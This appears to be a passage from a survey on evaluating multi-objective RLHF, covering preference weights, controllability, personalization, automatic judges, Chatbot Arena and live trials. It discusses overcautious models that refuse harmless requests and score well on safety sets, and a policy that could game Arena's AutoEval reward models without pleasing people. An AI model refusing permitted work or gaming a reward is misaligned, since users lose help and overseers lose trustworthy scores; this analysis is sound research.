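Panacea beat rewarded soups in its developers' test but lost to it on all three of Lee and colleagues' tasks. The gaps in the latter results are several times the standard deviation between runs, so random seeds are an unlikely explanation. Lee and colleagues' own version of Panacea may have lacked something the original had, although they tried three learning rates. The tasks and training settings also differed. On the Reddit summaries, Panacea still had the better inner product, so the reversal there also depends on the measure.

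Lee and colleagues had less success with MO-ODPO, a 2025 method from Gupta and colleagues that writes the preference weights into the prompt. Its front stayed collapsed, with nearly the same scores at every weighting. Training for four epochs (passes through the data) moved the front forward slightly but didn't spread it out. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to Llama-2-7B, whereas the original experiments trained all the parameters of a larger model, PaLM 2, for longer. They therefore attribute the collapse to their own set-up rather than to the method.

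They also suggest an explanation. MO-ODPO samples two responses, marks the one with the higher weighted sum of reward scores as preferred, and ignores the size of the gap. If one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness and the other scores 1 and 0.5, the first wins at every weighting, so the policy learns nothing about weights from that pair. If the second response scored 1 and 2 instead, the winner would depend on which objective had more weight. The policy therefore learns little about weights if the starting model rarely produces pairs of the second kind.

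This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Lee and colleagues also measured on BeaverTails, where their two reward models ranked most pairs of responses in opposite orders. If the training pairs conflicted that often, the policy should have learned to respond to the weights. Perhaps most of the disagreement was between responses to different prompts, which MO-ODPO never compares with each other.

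Bone Soups was sensitive to the mixture of rewards used to train each of its models. Its front collapsed at some mixtures, most severely at 0.6/0.4, which Lee and colleagues say the original paper recommends. They used 0.7/0.3 in their main comparison, where Bone Soups was the strongest rival. They also left out its extrapolation step, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. A developer who followed the recommended value in a similar set-up could have got a model that hardly responded to the user's weights.

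All these checks come from the developers of a competing method, who know their own system best and benefit when rivals do badly. Some of their choices make the checks more credible. They searched for good settings for Panacea and MO-ODPO, and they compared MAESTRO with Bone Soups at three learning rates and found MAESTRO ahead at each. The comparison of Panacea with rewarded soups is the closest to an independent one, since Lee and colleagues gain nothing from either rival beating the other.

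### Human judges

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a high reward-model score with held-out human judgments and safety tests. The usual obstacle is cost, which Gao and colleagues and Moskovitz and colleagues both give as their reason for using automatic scores as the ground truth. Lee and colleagues also use models for all their scoring.

Human voters in Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment judged a related system, a policy trained with the multi-objective reward model ArmoRM. But that policy had one fixed balance of objectives, and the voters gave an overall preference, so their votes don't show which objectives improved.

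Testing a full front with human raters would take many comparisons. If a new method truly wins 55% of comparisons with its rival on some objective, detecting that lead four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level takes about 780 comparisons. Repeating the test for each of eleven weightings on two objectives would take about 17,000. If the true win rate were 60%, about 195 comparisons would be enough for each test, and testing only three weightings on both objectives would take fewer than 1,200 in all.

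Even the smaller test could catch failures that reward models miss if it included ordinary questions as well as hostile ones. Raters would probably notice if a model refused to discuss yogurt. They would be less reliable on factual accuracy unless they checked the claims, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study often overlooked errors in confident answers.

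## Whether users get the trade-off they ask for

A model with adjustable preference weights is controllable if raising the weight on an objective improves its responses on that objective by an amount the user can predict. A good Pareto front doesn't guarantee this, because a model can write good responses at every setting and still give users little control.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained sets of models with Zhou and colleagues' method, which produces a separate model for every weighting of the objectives. One set balanced helpfulness against correctness, and another balanced helpfulness against concision. The table gives average scores from the reward model ArmoRM on 400 prompts, with generation settings that discourage repetition. The last three columns describe the concision set.

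| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness (correctness set) | Correctness | Helpfulness (concision set) | Verbosity (lower is better) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting model* | *0.600* | *0.607* | *0.600* | *0.386* | *88* |
| 0.1 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 0.537 | 0.274 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.547 | 0.284 | 35 |
| 0.4 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.330 | 52 |
| 0.6 | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.645 | 0.426 | 99 |
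| 0.8 | 0.665 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.505 | 141 |

The correctness set beats the starting model on both objectives at every weighting, but its helpfulness scores stay within 0.016 of each other, so a user who moved the weight from 0.1 to 0.8 would hardly notice. In the concision set, response length does change with the weight, but unevenly. Moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds two words to the average response, and moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 47.

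He and colleagues measure controllability with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. They rank a method's settings once by the weights requested and once by the balance of rewards that resulted, then calculate

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

On humour and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context had a larger hypervolume than rewarded soups (6.69 against 6.10) but a lower tau (0.78 against 1.00). Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.78 means about six pairs were in the wrong order. The method proposed by He and colleagues had the highest hypervolume and a tau of 1.00. They used reward models for all these scores and acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

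Tau can be high even if raising the weight on an objective sometimes lowers the score for it. In a second experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez published scores for eleven weightings. In 53 of the 55 pairs of weightings, the one with more weight on helpfulness also had the higher helpfulness score, which gives a tau of 0.93. But raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the helpfulness score from 5.80 to 4.75 and slightly raised the harm score, from 11.76 to 11.97. A user who asked for that increase would get a model that is worse on both objectives. Each model came from a single training run, so chance may explain the reversal.

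Tau also doesn't measure how far the responses move. He and colleagues try to control this distance by penalizing the policy when its average rewards differ too much from the requested weights. A request for 0.8 and 0.2 pushes the two average rewards towards 0.8 and 0.2. The reward model's scale determines what a reward of 0.8 means for an actual response.

### What "80% harmless" means

A model needs training to interpret an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." When Lee and colleagues gave such instructions to the untrained base model, its scores covered a range four to five times narrower than the trained policy's. The meaning of the percentages also depends on how the rewards are scaled.

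Scores for different objectives can be on very different scales. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, trained models to answer maths problems helpfully and briefly. On 500 sample prompts, the helpfulness scores ran from −25.38 to 11.06 and the brevity scores from 0 to 0.73, a range about 50 times narrower. The researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 before weighting them. Without this step, equal weights would probably have given brevity very little influence.

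A much smaller change of scale can also matter. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the policy could give one of three replies. The table shows invented scores for each reply and the weighted sums before and after doubling every helpfulness score.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 80% harmless | 80% harmless, doubled | 50% harmless | 50% harmless, doubled |
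|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no warnings | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.10 | **2.10** |
| Answer, with risks and advice to ask a pharmacist | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.10 | **1.40** | **1.25** | 2.00 |
| "Please ask your doctor" | −1.0 | 1.8 | **1.24** | 1.04 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The doubling changes the winner under both weightings. In general, doubling one reward's scale turns a weight of *w* on it into an effective weight of

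$$w' = \frac{2w}{1+w}.$$

A 20% weight on helpfulness therefore acts like 33% on the old scale, and "80% harmless" now produces what "67% harmless" produced before.

Rescaling every reward to a common range makes the weights more comparable, but what a weight means still depends on the responses used to set the range. If one extreme response widens an objective's original range, rescaling shrinks the differences between ordinary responses on that objective.

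People also seldom think in ratios. Someone asking about taking ibuprofen with something else probably wants a straight answer, and a warning if the combination is dangerous. Kim and colleagues point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may set weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model they didn't intend.

Software could instead work out the weights from plain-language requests, as He et al. suggest. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) tries this for robots. Participants looked at pictures of indoor scenes and described how a robot should behave, and a program turned their descriptions into weights. Participants rated the program's rules and explanations, but the robot didn't act on the weights during the user study, so they couldn't judge whether it did what they had asked.

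*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) uses a user's choices between responses to estimate the weight they give each objective. Kim and colleagues object that such methods need data from every user, and that this data can be costly to collect, noisy and soon out of date.

### Objectives that need a control

Users need a control only where objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can identify conflicting objectives before training. They paired helpfulness with four qualities scored by people in HelpSteer and three scored by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. For verbosity, they trained one set of models towards longer responses and another towards shorter ones.

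For each pair of objectives, the conflict rate is the share of labelled response pairs on which the two objectives favour different responses. The correlation is between the two objectives' reward scores across responses from the model before training. The last column shows how often training improved both objectives.

| Second objective | Scores from | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weightings that improved both |
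|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Concision | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

The measurements predicted the results well for the human-scored data but failed for the GPT-4-scored data, where high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve. The models trained on UltraFeedback wrote repetitive responses that averaged up to about 970 words. Tsoi and Dönmez generated the responses again with settings that discourage repetition, which cut their length by more than half and raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. Average honesty, instruction-following and helpfulness were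 then higher than the starting model's at every weighting, but truthfulness was still lower.

Much of the apparent conflict may therefore have come from runaway text. The same reward model scored both versions, so the experiment can't show whether the answers were better or the reward model was just biased against repetition.

The new settings also change the results for the human-scored data. On average, complexity and verbosity rose with helpfulness at every weighting, which leaves concision as the only HelpSteer setting with a clear trade-off. Where objectives reinforce each other, Tsoi and Dönmez call a dial "a false choice", because one well-trained model serves both.

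### A few policies for many preferences

Even where users need a choice, a few policies may be enough. Kim and colleagues' method, PALM, looks for a small set in which, for every possible weighting, at least one policy earns close to the highest achievable weighted reward. It starts with a policy for one weighting on a grid and checks which other weightings that policy serves well enough. It then adds a policy for the worst-served weighting, repeats until the grid is covered, and removes redundant policies.

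PALM can often establish that an existing policy is close to the best possible for a given weighting, without training a new one. Suppose the highest achievable weighted reward is 1.0 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.9 with all the weight on harmlessness. A policy's reward at equal weights is the average of its rewards at those two extremes, so it can't exceed 0.95. If an existing policy scores 0.93 at equal weights, it is within about 2% of the best possible reward, so training another would gain almost nothing.

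| Task | Objectives | Weightings in the grid | Policies produced | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Chat assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer prompts | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

These sets generally had a smaller worst-case shortfall than sets of the same size with evenly spaced or random weightings, except for a few of the smallest sets. Evenly spaced weightings can include a policy that behaves much like another in the set. When Kim and colleagues asked "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", the model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as a model with all its weight on one objective. The model with the weights PALM chose, about 0.70 and 0.30, gave an answer that differed from those at both extremes.

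The guarantee covers the weighted sum of the rewards but not the balance between them. Very different results can have the same sum, so under PALM, a user who wants an even balance could count as equally well served by either extreme. Kim and colleagues suggest letting people choose from the set by looking at sample responses. Users then wouldn't have to state a ratio, but the experiments didn't test this with people.

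A short menu is also easier to check for safety, because a developer can test five models thoroughly against attacks but can't do the same for every setting in a continuous range. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) warns that users could turn down the weight on harmlessness, and recommends that developers test the available settings and restrict them where needed.

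When a request falls between two trained weightings, the developer can use the nearest model or merge the two neighbours. Tsoi and Dönmez compared both options with models trained directly at the requested weights. The merged models' scores differed from the directly trained models' by an average of 1.11 for helpfulness and 1.18 for harm, roughly a tenth of each score's full range. The nearest of six models was slightly closer on helpfulness (1.06) but about twice as far off on harm (2.32).

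### Learning each user's preferences

Personalized preference learning predicts what each user will prefer from their earlier choices, without using stated weights. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | How often the majority vote matches each user |
|---|---|---|---|
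| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with opposing tastes | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human raters | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models standing in for users | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where users disagreed most. When disagreement was strong, the gap between methods reached 36%. The most accurate method, which learned a numerical profile of each user along with patterns that users share, beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. On the Reddit summaries, all but one method performed about as well as a single reward model for everyone. The exception, which gave a language model the user's three most relevant past choices, did little better than guessing on all three datasets.

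The method with the highest average accuracy wasn't the fairest. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. For this user, a separate reward model worked well, the method with the highest average accuracy worked only partly, and the shared reward model failed.

Dong and colleagues also tested new users who had supplied 30 to 300 comparisons. A method that learns from other users how to generalize from a few examples performed almost as well as reward models trained on a user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user performed barely better than using the shared reward model.

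Personalizing a general reward model by fine-tuning it on individual users' choices also lowered its accuracy on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The losses occurred with the two synthetic datasets, while accuracy stayed largely stable with the Reddit summaries. The study didn't train any policies on these reward models, so it doesn't show how much less safe the resulting responses would be.

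### Whether people have tried the controls

A search of preprints published since 2025 found no study in which people set the weights on a language model's objectives themselves, or chose between versions trained with different weights. The closest is *UC-MOA* (2025), which introduces a multi-objective training method and tests it with 12 volunteers. For each of five prompts, the volunteers compared an answer from the new method with one from Rewards-in-Context and picked the one that better combined humour and helpfulness. The new method won 46 of the 60 votes.

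By a standard test, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, but the test assumes the votes are independent. All 12 people judged the same five pairs, so one unusually good answer could win up to 12 votes. The volunteers also couldn't set weights, so their votes can't show whether users get the balance they ask for.

### The case for one blend

Some of this evidence suggests that one well-chosen blend would serve most users. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with human choices in Dong and colleagues' study, a majority vote matched each rater's choices at least 81% of the time, leaving little for personalization to improve. Tsoi and Dönmez found that several objectives can improve together without a control for adjusting the trade-off. A single blend also avoids the loss of safety that personalization can cause, and developers can test it more thoroughly.

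The Reddit result is based on five raters, whom Dong and colleagues chose for having labelled the most pairs. They judged summaries, and people may disagree less about summaries than about how cautious an assistant should be. If a rater's own vote counts towards the majority, that also inflates the rater's agreement with it. Five people flipping coins would each agree with their majority about 69% of the time. A high average can also hide a minority of users who are badly served, though the clearest example in the study is a simulated user.

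A single blend for all users is easier to defend for qualities such as correctness, which hardly anyone wants less of, than for length or refusals. Tsoi and Dönmez's concision models showed a real trade-off in length, and Arena voters penalized refusals, while Anthropic's paid raters often rewarded them.

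## Standard benchmarks, automatic judges and public votes

Most papers on RLHF methods supplement their reward scores with tests that other researchers designed. A language model serves as an automatic judge, picking the better of two responses to produce a win rate against a baseline. Sets of harmful requests test safety, and sets of dangerous-sounding but harmless requests test for needless refusal. Exam-style questions show whether training has damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning.

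Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use several of these tests in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, though their method adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs instead of training it with RLHF. They take harmful requests from two public sets, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct, and test honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A Qwen model judges the responses.

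### Safety and needless refusal

A safety set measures how often a model avoids giving a harmful answer to a harmful request, so a model that replies "I can't help with that" to every message gets a perfect score. In the GAPO paper, a policy trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts and got close to a perfect score.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, detects this failure. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The invented results below show why developers need both kinds of prompt. Each model gets 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

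| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Right decisions, equal numbers | Right decisions, nine harmful to one harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90.0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.0% |
| More cautious | 96% | 30% | 83% | **93.4%** |
| Less cautious | 92% | 12% | **90%** | 91.6% |

The useless model in the first row, which refuses everything, has the highest safety score. Combining harmful and harmless prompts into one score doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on the proportion of each. With nine harmful prompts for every harmless one, the model that refuses everything scores 90%, and the more cautious of the two usable models overtakes the less cautious one.

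Neither mix resembles real traffic. If a million requests included 1,000 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, the more cautious model would answer 40 fewer of the harmful ones and refuse 1,800 more of the harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how bad the 40 answers would be, which refusal rates don't measure.

### Checking for lost ability

Training for one quality can damage others, so developers also rerun general tests. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* lists the tests for Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. They include MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and IFEval for following precise instructions.

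Safety scores cannot replace these checks. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues suppressed a random 15% of the attention heads in Qwen3-8B, the components the model uses to relate the words of a text to each other. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.68 to 0.57. Its harmlessness score rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on one set of harmful requests and hardly changed on the other, so a developer who tracked only harmlessness might have mistaken the damage for an improvement.

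Small score changes on general tests may be noise. Lambert gives the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model as 0.22 points on MMLU, 0.88 on IFEval and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The difference between two models' scores, when each is run once, has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. A one-point drop on MMLU therefore probably reflects a real change, but the same drop on GPQA could easily be chance.

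Higher scores can also come from overlap between training and test data. The Tülu 3 team found TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 scored for truthfulness, honesty and other qualities. If a model trained on UltraFeedback improves on TruthfulQA, the gain may come partly from memorized questions and partly from greater honesty.

### What an automatic judge does

The two best-known tests with automatic judges are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Both compare every model with a single reference model, or anchor. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, some from the HH-RLHF dataset. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 difficult queries, such as software problems and logic puzzles, and 250 creative writing tasks, all from Chatbot Arena.

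*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the instructions for the Arena-Hard judge. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares both responses with that answer, corrects any mistakes it finds, and considers whether the responses are helpful, relevant and concise.

The result is one overall verdict, which doesn't show which objective improved. It also depends on how the judge weighs the objectives, which may differ from the weights a user chose. A gain in harmlessness may not appear, because software problems and logic puzzles seldom give a model a chance to do harm.

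Judges often favour a response because of its position. If two models are equally good but the judge picks the first response 60% of the time, a developer who always puts the new model first would report a 60% win rate. Arena-Hard has the judge assess each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, which brings the average win rate back to 50%. But when the verdict changes with the order, the two assessments give little evidence about which response is better.

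Length has a large effect too. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to answer more briefly or at greater length, and its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from about 23% to 64%. They developed a correction that fits a statistical model of the judge's choices and estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the range shrank to about 42% to 52%.

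The company that runs Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reported in 2026 that language-model judges also favour their own responses, choosing them 70% more often than people do. At that rate, if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68% when acting as judge.

This bias may not cancel out when a developer compares two policies trained from the same base model, if one of them learned from labels written by the judge or a closely related model. A Llama model trained on UltraFeedback has learned GPT-4's preferences, so a GPT judge may overrate it. Using a judge from another family reduces the risk but can change other parts of the evaluation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which replaces Arena-Hard's default judge, GPT-4.1, with Claude and Gemini models, cautions that the providers' code and generation settings also differ. It adds that disagreement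 between its repeated runs in May and August may partly reflect changes to the judge model itself.

Judges with openly available parameters avoid such unannounced changes. *JudgeArena* (2026) combines AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and two related tests in one program and lets users swap the judge. It reports that open models, with its settings, match or beat commercial judges on datasets of human preferences.

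### How well judges predict public votes

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict the outcome it is supposed to stand for. The outcome that matters for a chat assistant is how well it serves its users. Since researchers can rarely measure this, they usually check automatic judges against the public votes on Chatbot Arena.

The published correlations are high. Dubois and colleagues report that correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 98.6% for the original Arena-Hard.

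Don-Yehiya and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they ranked 22 more recent models with Arena-Hard v2.0, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and each model in turn as the anchor. Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and Arena's averaged 0.48, so the judge put about 60 of the 231 pairs of models in the opposite order from voters. Tau ranged from 0.32 with the worst anchor, OpenAI's o3, to 0.58 with the best.

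The anchor explains only part of the mismatch, since tau was still only 0.495 when the judge compared every model directly with every other. Four other judges scored between 0.33 and 0.51 on the same measure. Tau is usually lower than other correlations calculated from the same data, so 0.48 and 98.6% aren't directly comparable. The human ranking also covers all kinds of conversation, while most Arena-Hard prompts are difficult technical problems, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in tasks rather than poor judgement.

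### Why a high correlation can miss a small gain

Even a correlation of 0.98 may be of little use for comparing two training methods. Researchers calculate such correlations across models that range from weak to excellent, which even a crude test can rank roughly correctly. Two policies trained from the same base model are usually much closer in quality.

Let σ<sub>q</sub> be the spread (standard deviation) of the models' true quality and σ<sub>e</sub> the spread of the test's errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation between test scores and true quality is

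$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

A test whose errors stay the same size correlates less with quality when the models are closer in quality. If quality has a spread of 100 Arena points across a set of models and the test's errors have a spread of 15, the correlation between test scores and quality is 0.99. The nine policies that Frick and colleagues trained from one Llama model had Arena scores with a spread of only about 17 points. With that spread, the correlation would be 0.75, and with a spread of 10 points it would be 0.55.

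The next table shows how often this test would put the better of two models first.

| True lead in Arena points | Votes the better model would win | Chance that the test ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 57% | 99% |
| 20 | 53% | 83% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 68% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 59% |

Adding prompts reduces random error, but a benchmark may not have enough of them. When two policies are compared through an anchor, a prompt helps to separate them only if the judge gives them different verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55-to-45 advantage on such prompts takes 617 of them, with an 80% chance of success in a one-sided test. Since many prompts produce the same verdict for both policies, the benchmark would need between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total, depending on the anchor, and Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. A 60-to-40 advantage would take at most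 341.

An anchor that is far better or worse than the models under test wastes the most prompts. As the anchor, the o3 model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those results don't show how the other models compare with each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise researchers with a new training method to have the judge compare it directly with the existing method.

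Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce consistent errors. If a judge gives longer answers a bonus worth 20 Arena points, a training method that only makes answers longer will appear to gain 20 points in every run of the test. Such a bonus may barely affect the correlation across very different models, but it can account for the entire measured difference between two policies trained from the same base model.

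### What public voters judge

Arena's anonymous votes are closer to ordinary use than an automatic judge's verdicts, because visitors ask about what interests them and judge the answers by their own standards. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

These figures amount to about one vote for every nine conversations, although some conversations involve only one model, so there is nothing to vote on. The voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models and then chose to vote, so they may differ from people who use a bank's chatbot or a school's AI tutor. They also vote soon after reading, before they have acted on the advice or submitted the essay.

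Many voters cannot easily tell whether a reply is true. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that blends two objectives, votes and checks of factual claims, and set the default weight of the checks at 25%. Arena says it has labelled more than two million claims for this purpose.

Votes also reward presentation. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment called style control. To the strength β that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives each model, style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting. With length alone, the probability that model A wins is

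$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B},$$

where ℓ is the length of each reply and γ measures how strongly voters favour the longer one. (The published version also standardizes *z*.) Suppose A's reply has 300 tokens and B's has 100, so that *z* = 0.5, and that γ is 0.6. If the two models are equally strong, A still wins 57% of such votes. Without the length term, the fit would attribute that advantage to A's strength and put A about 52 points ahead.

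After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that a later version of the adjustment, which also accounts for emoji and emotional tone, lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

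Style control cannot show how people would have voted if the same content had been shorter. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that length may correlate with real quality, for example when a reply explains its reasoning step by step. In that case, the adjustment removes some of the effect of quality too. Style control is also a poor fit for some objectives, such as letting users choose the length of replies, because it removes part of the effect the developer wants to test.

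### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues allege that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Their main complaint is that developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site, see the scores and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Most of them work for Cohere, which also submits models to Arena, and they disclose this.

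Choosing the version with the best measured score tends to overstate quality, even if all the versions are identical. If *N* versions have normally distributed scores with standard deviation *s*, the highest score exceeds the mean by *c*<sub>N</sub>*s* on average, where *c*<sub>N</sub> is about 1.54 for 10 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The two sides disagree about the size of the effect, and Singh and colleagues give two different figures for their own simulation. The last column shows the spread that each estimate implies.

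| Source of the estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied spread *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| Arena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

In its reply, Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate implies a spread of 5 points, or a 95% interval of about ±10, which is roughly the uncertainty it reports for models with a few thousand votes. The estimate therefore seems to account only for random variation in the votes, as if all 50 versions were equally good.

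Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replies that the intervals overlap. Each score has a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that can choose between scores gains an advantage because of that margin. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and their intervals also overlapped.

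Votes cast after release gradually remove the part of a model's lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing the version Arena's voters like most. Arena considers such selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want, but otherwise the developer has fitted the model to the test. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first public responses didn't address the selective publication of scores.

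This concern arose in practice with Llama 4, when Meta's high-scoring entry was a version customized for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to change its own policies. The ordinary version did much worse on the site, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

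The dispute also covers data, because developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all these prompts. When they fine-tuned a model, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an automatic judge, not human voters, produced these win rates. The finding still matters for developers who report Arena-Hard scores, because training on prompts that resemble the test can more than double a score without a better training method.

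The platform has since tightened some rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that a model tested privately keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it receives enough fresh votes. A model with an early-release score must also be identical to the version later released to the public. Developers may still test several private versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. The company also has a commercial interest in good relations with the firms it ranks. LMArena (2026), as it was then called, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with and said it earns revenue from paid evaluations.

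### The leaderboard in late 2026

By November 2026 the leading models' scores were too close for many of their ranks to mean much. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家, puts the top ten between 1,501 and 1,527 points. With a 26-point lead, the first-placed model would win about 54% of votes against the tenth. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

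Few academic groups could collect enough votes to test a training method this way. In the same table, a model with 4,262 votes had a margin of ±10 points, and one with 27,193 votes had ±5. If a new method improved a policy by 10 points, confirming the gain through the general leaderboard would take roughly 25,000 votes for each version. If people voted directly between the two versions, it would take about 9,500 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

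Since July 2026, Arena has also published AutoEval scores, which rank models using reward models built from millions of its users' votes. Arena presents the scores as immediate ratings to use while human votes accumulate. AutoEval gives RLHF developers another held-out reward model, but a policy optimized against reward models trained on Arena's public data could score well on it without winning more human votes.

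## Trials in live products

An A/B test compares two trained models on the users of a live product. The company randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, called arms. One arm keeps the current model and the other gets the new one. After some days or weeks, the company compares what users in each arm did.

Randomly assigning users to the current model or a new one lets a trial test whether the new model changes their behaviour. Users differ in age, mood and purpose, but random assignment spreads those differences about evenly across the two groups, and a holiday or an app redesign affects both groups at once. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the new model caused the difference. Offline scores support conclusions about users' behaviour only with further assumptions about labels, reward models, prompts and judges.

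A live trial measures the combined effect of every difference between its arms, including speed. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) artificially delayed replies on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. One extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two shortened them by 6%. A model that writes better replies but takes longer to produce them could therefore do worse in a trial than a faster model.

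### What companies count

Reactions such as a heart or a thumbs-up arrive within seconds, but few users leave them. Retention, meaning whether users come back, matters more commercially, but a test of 30-day retention takes at least 30 days and has to keep each user on the same model throughout. Complaints include a thumbs-down, a written report or a request for another answer. Users also complain in their next message, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find previously unknown faults from how users respond.

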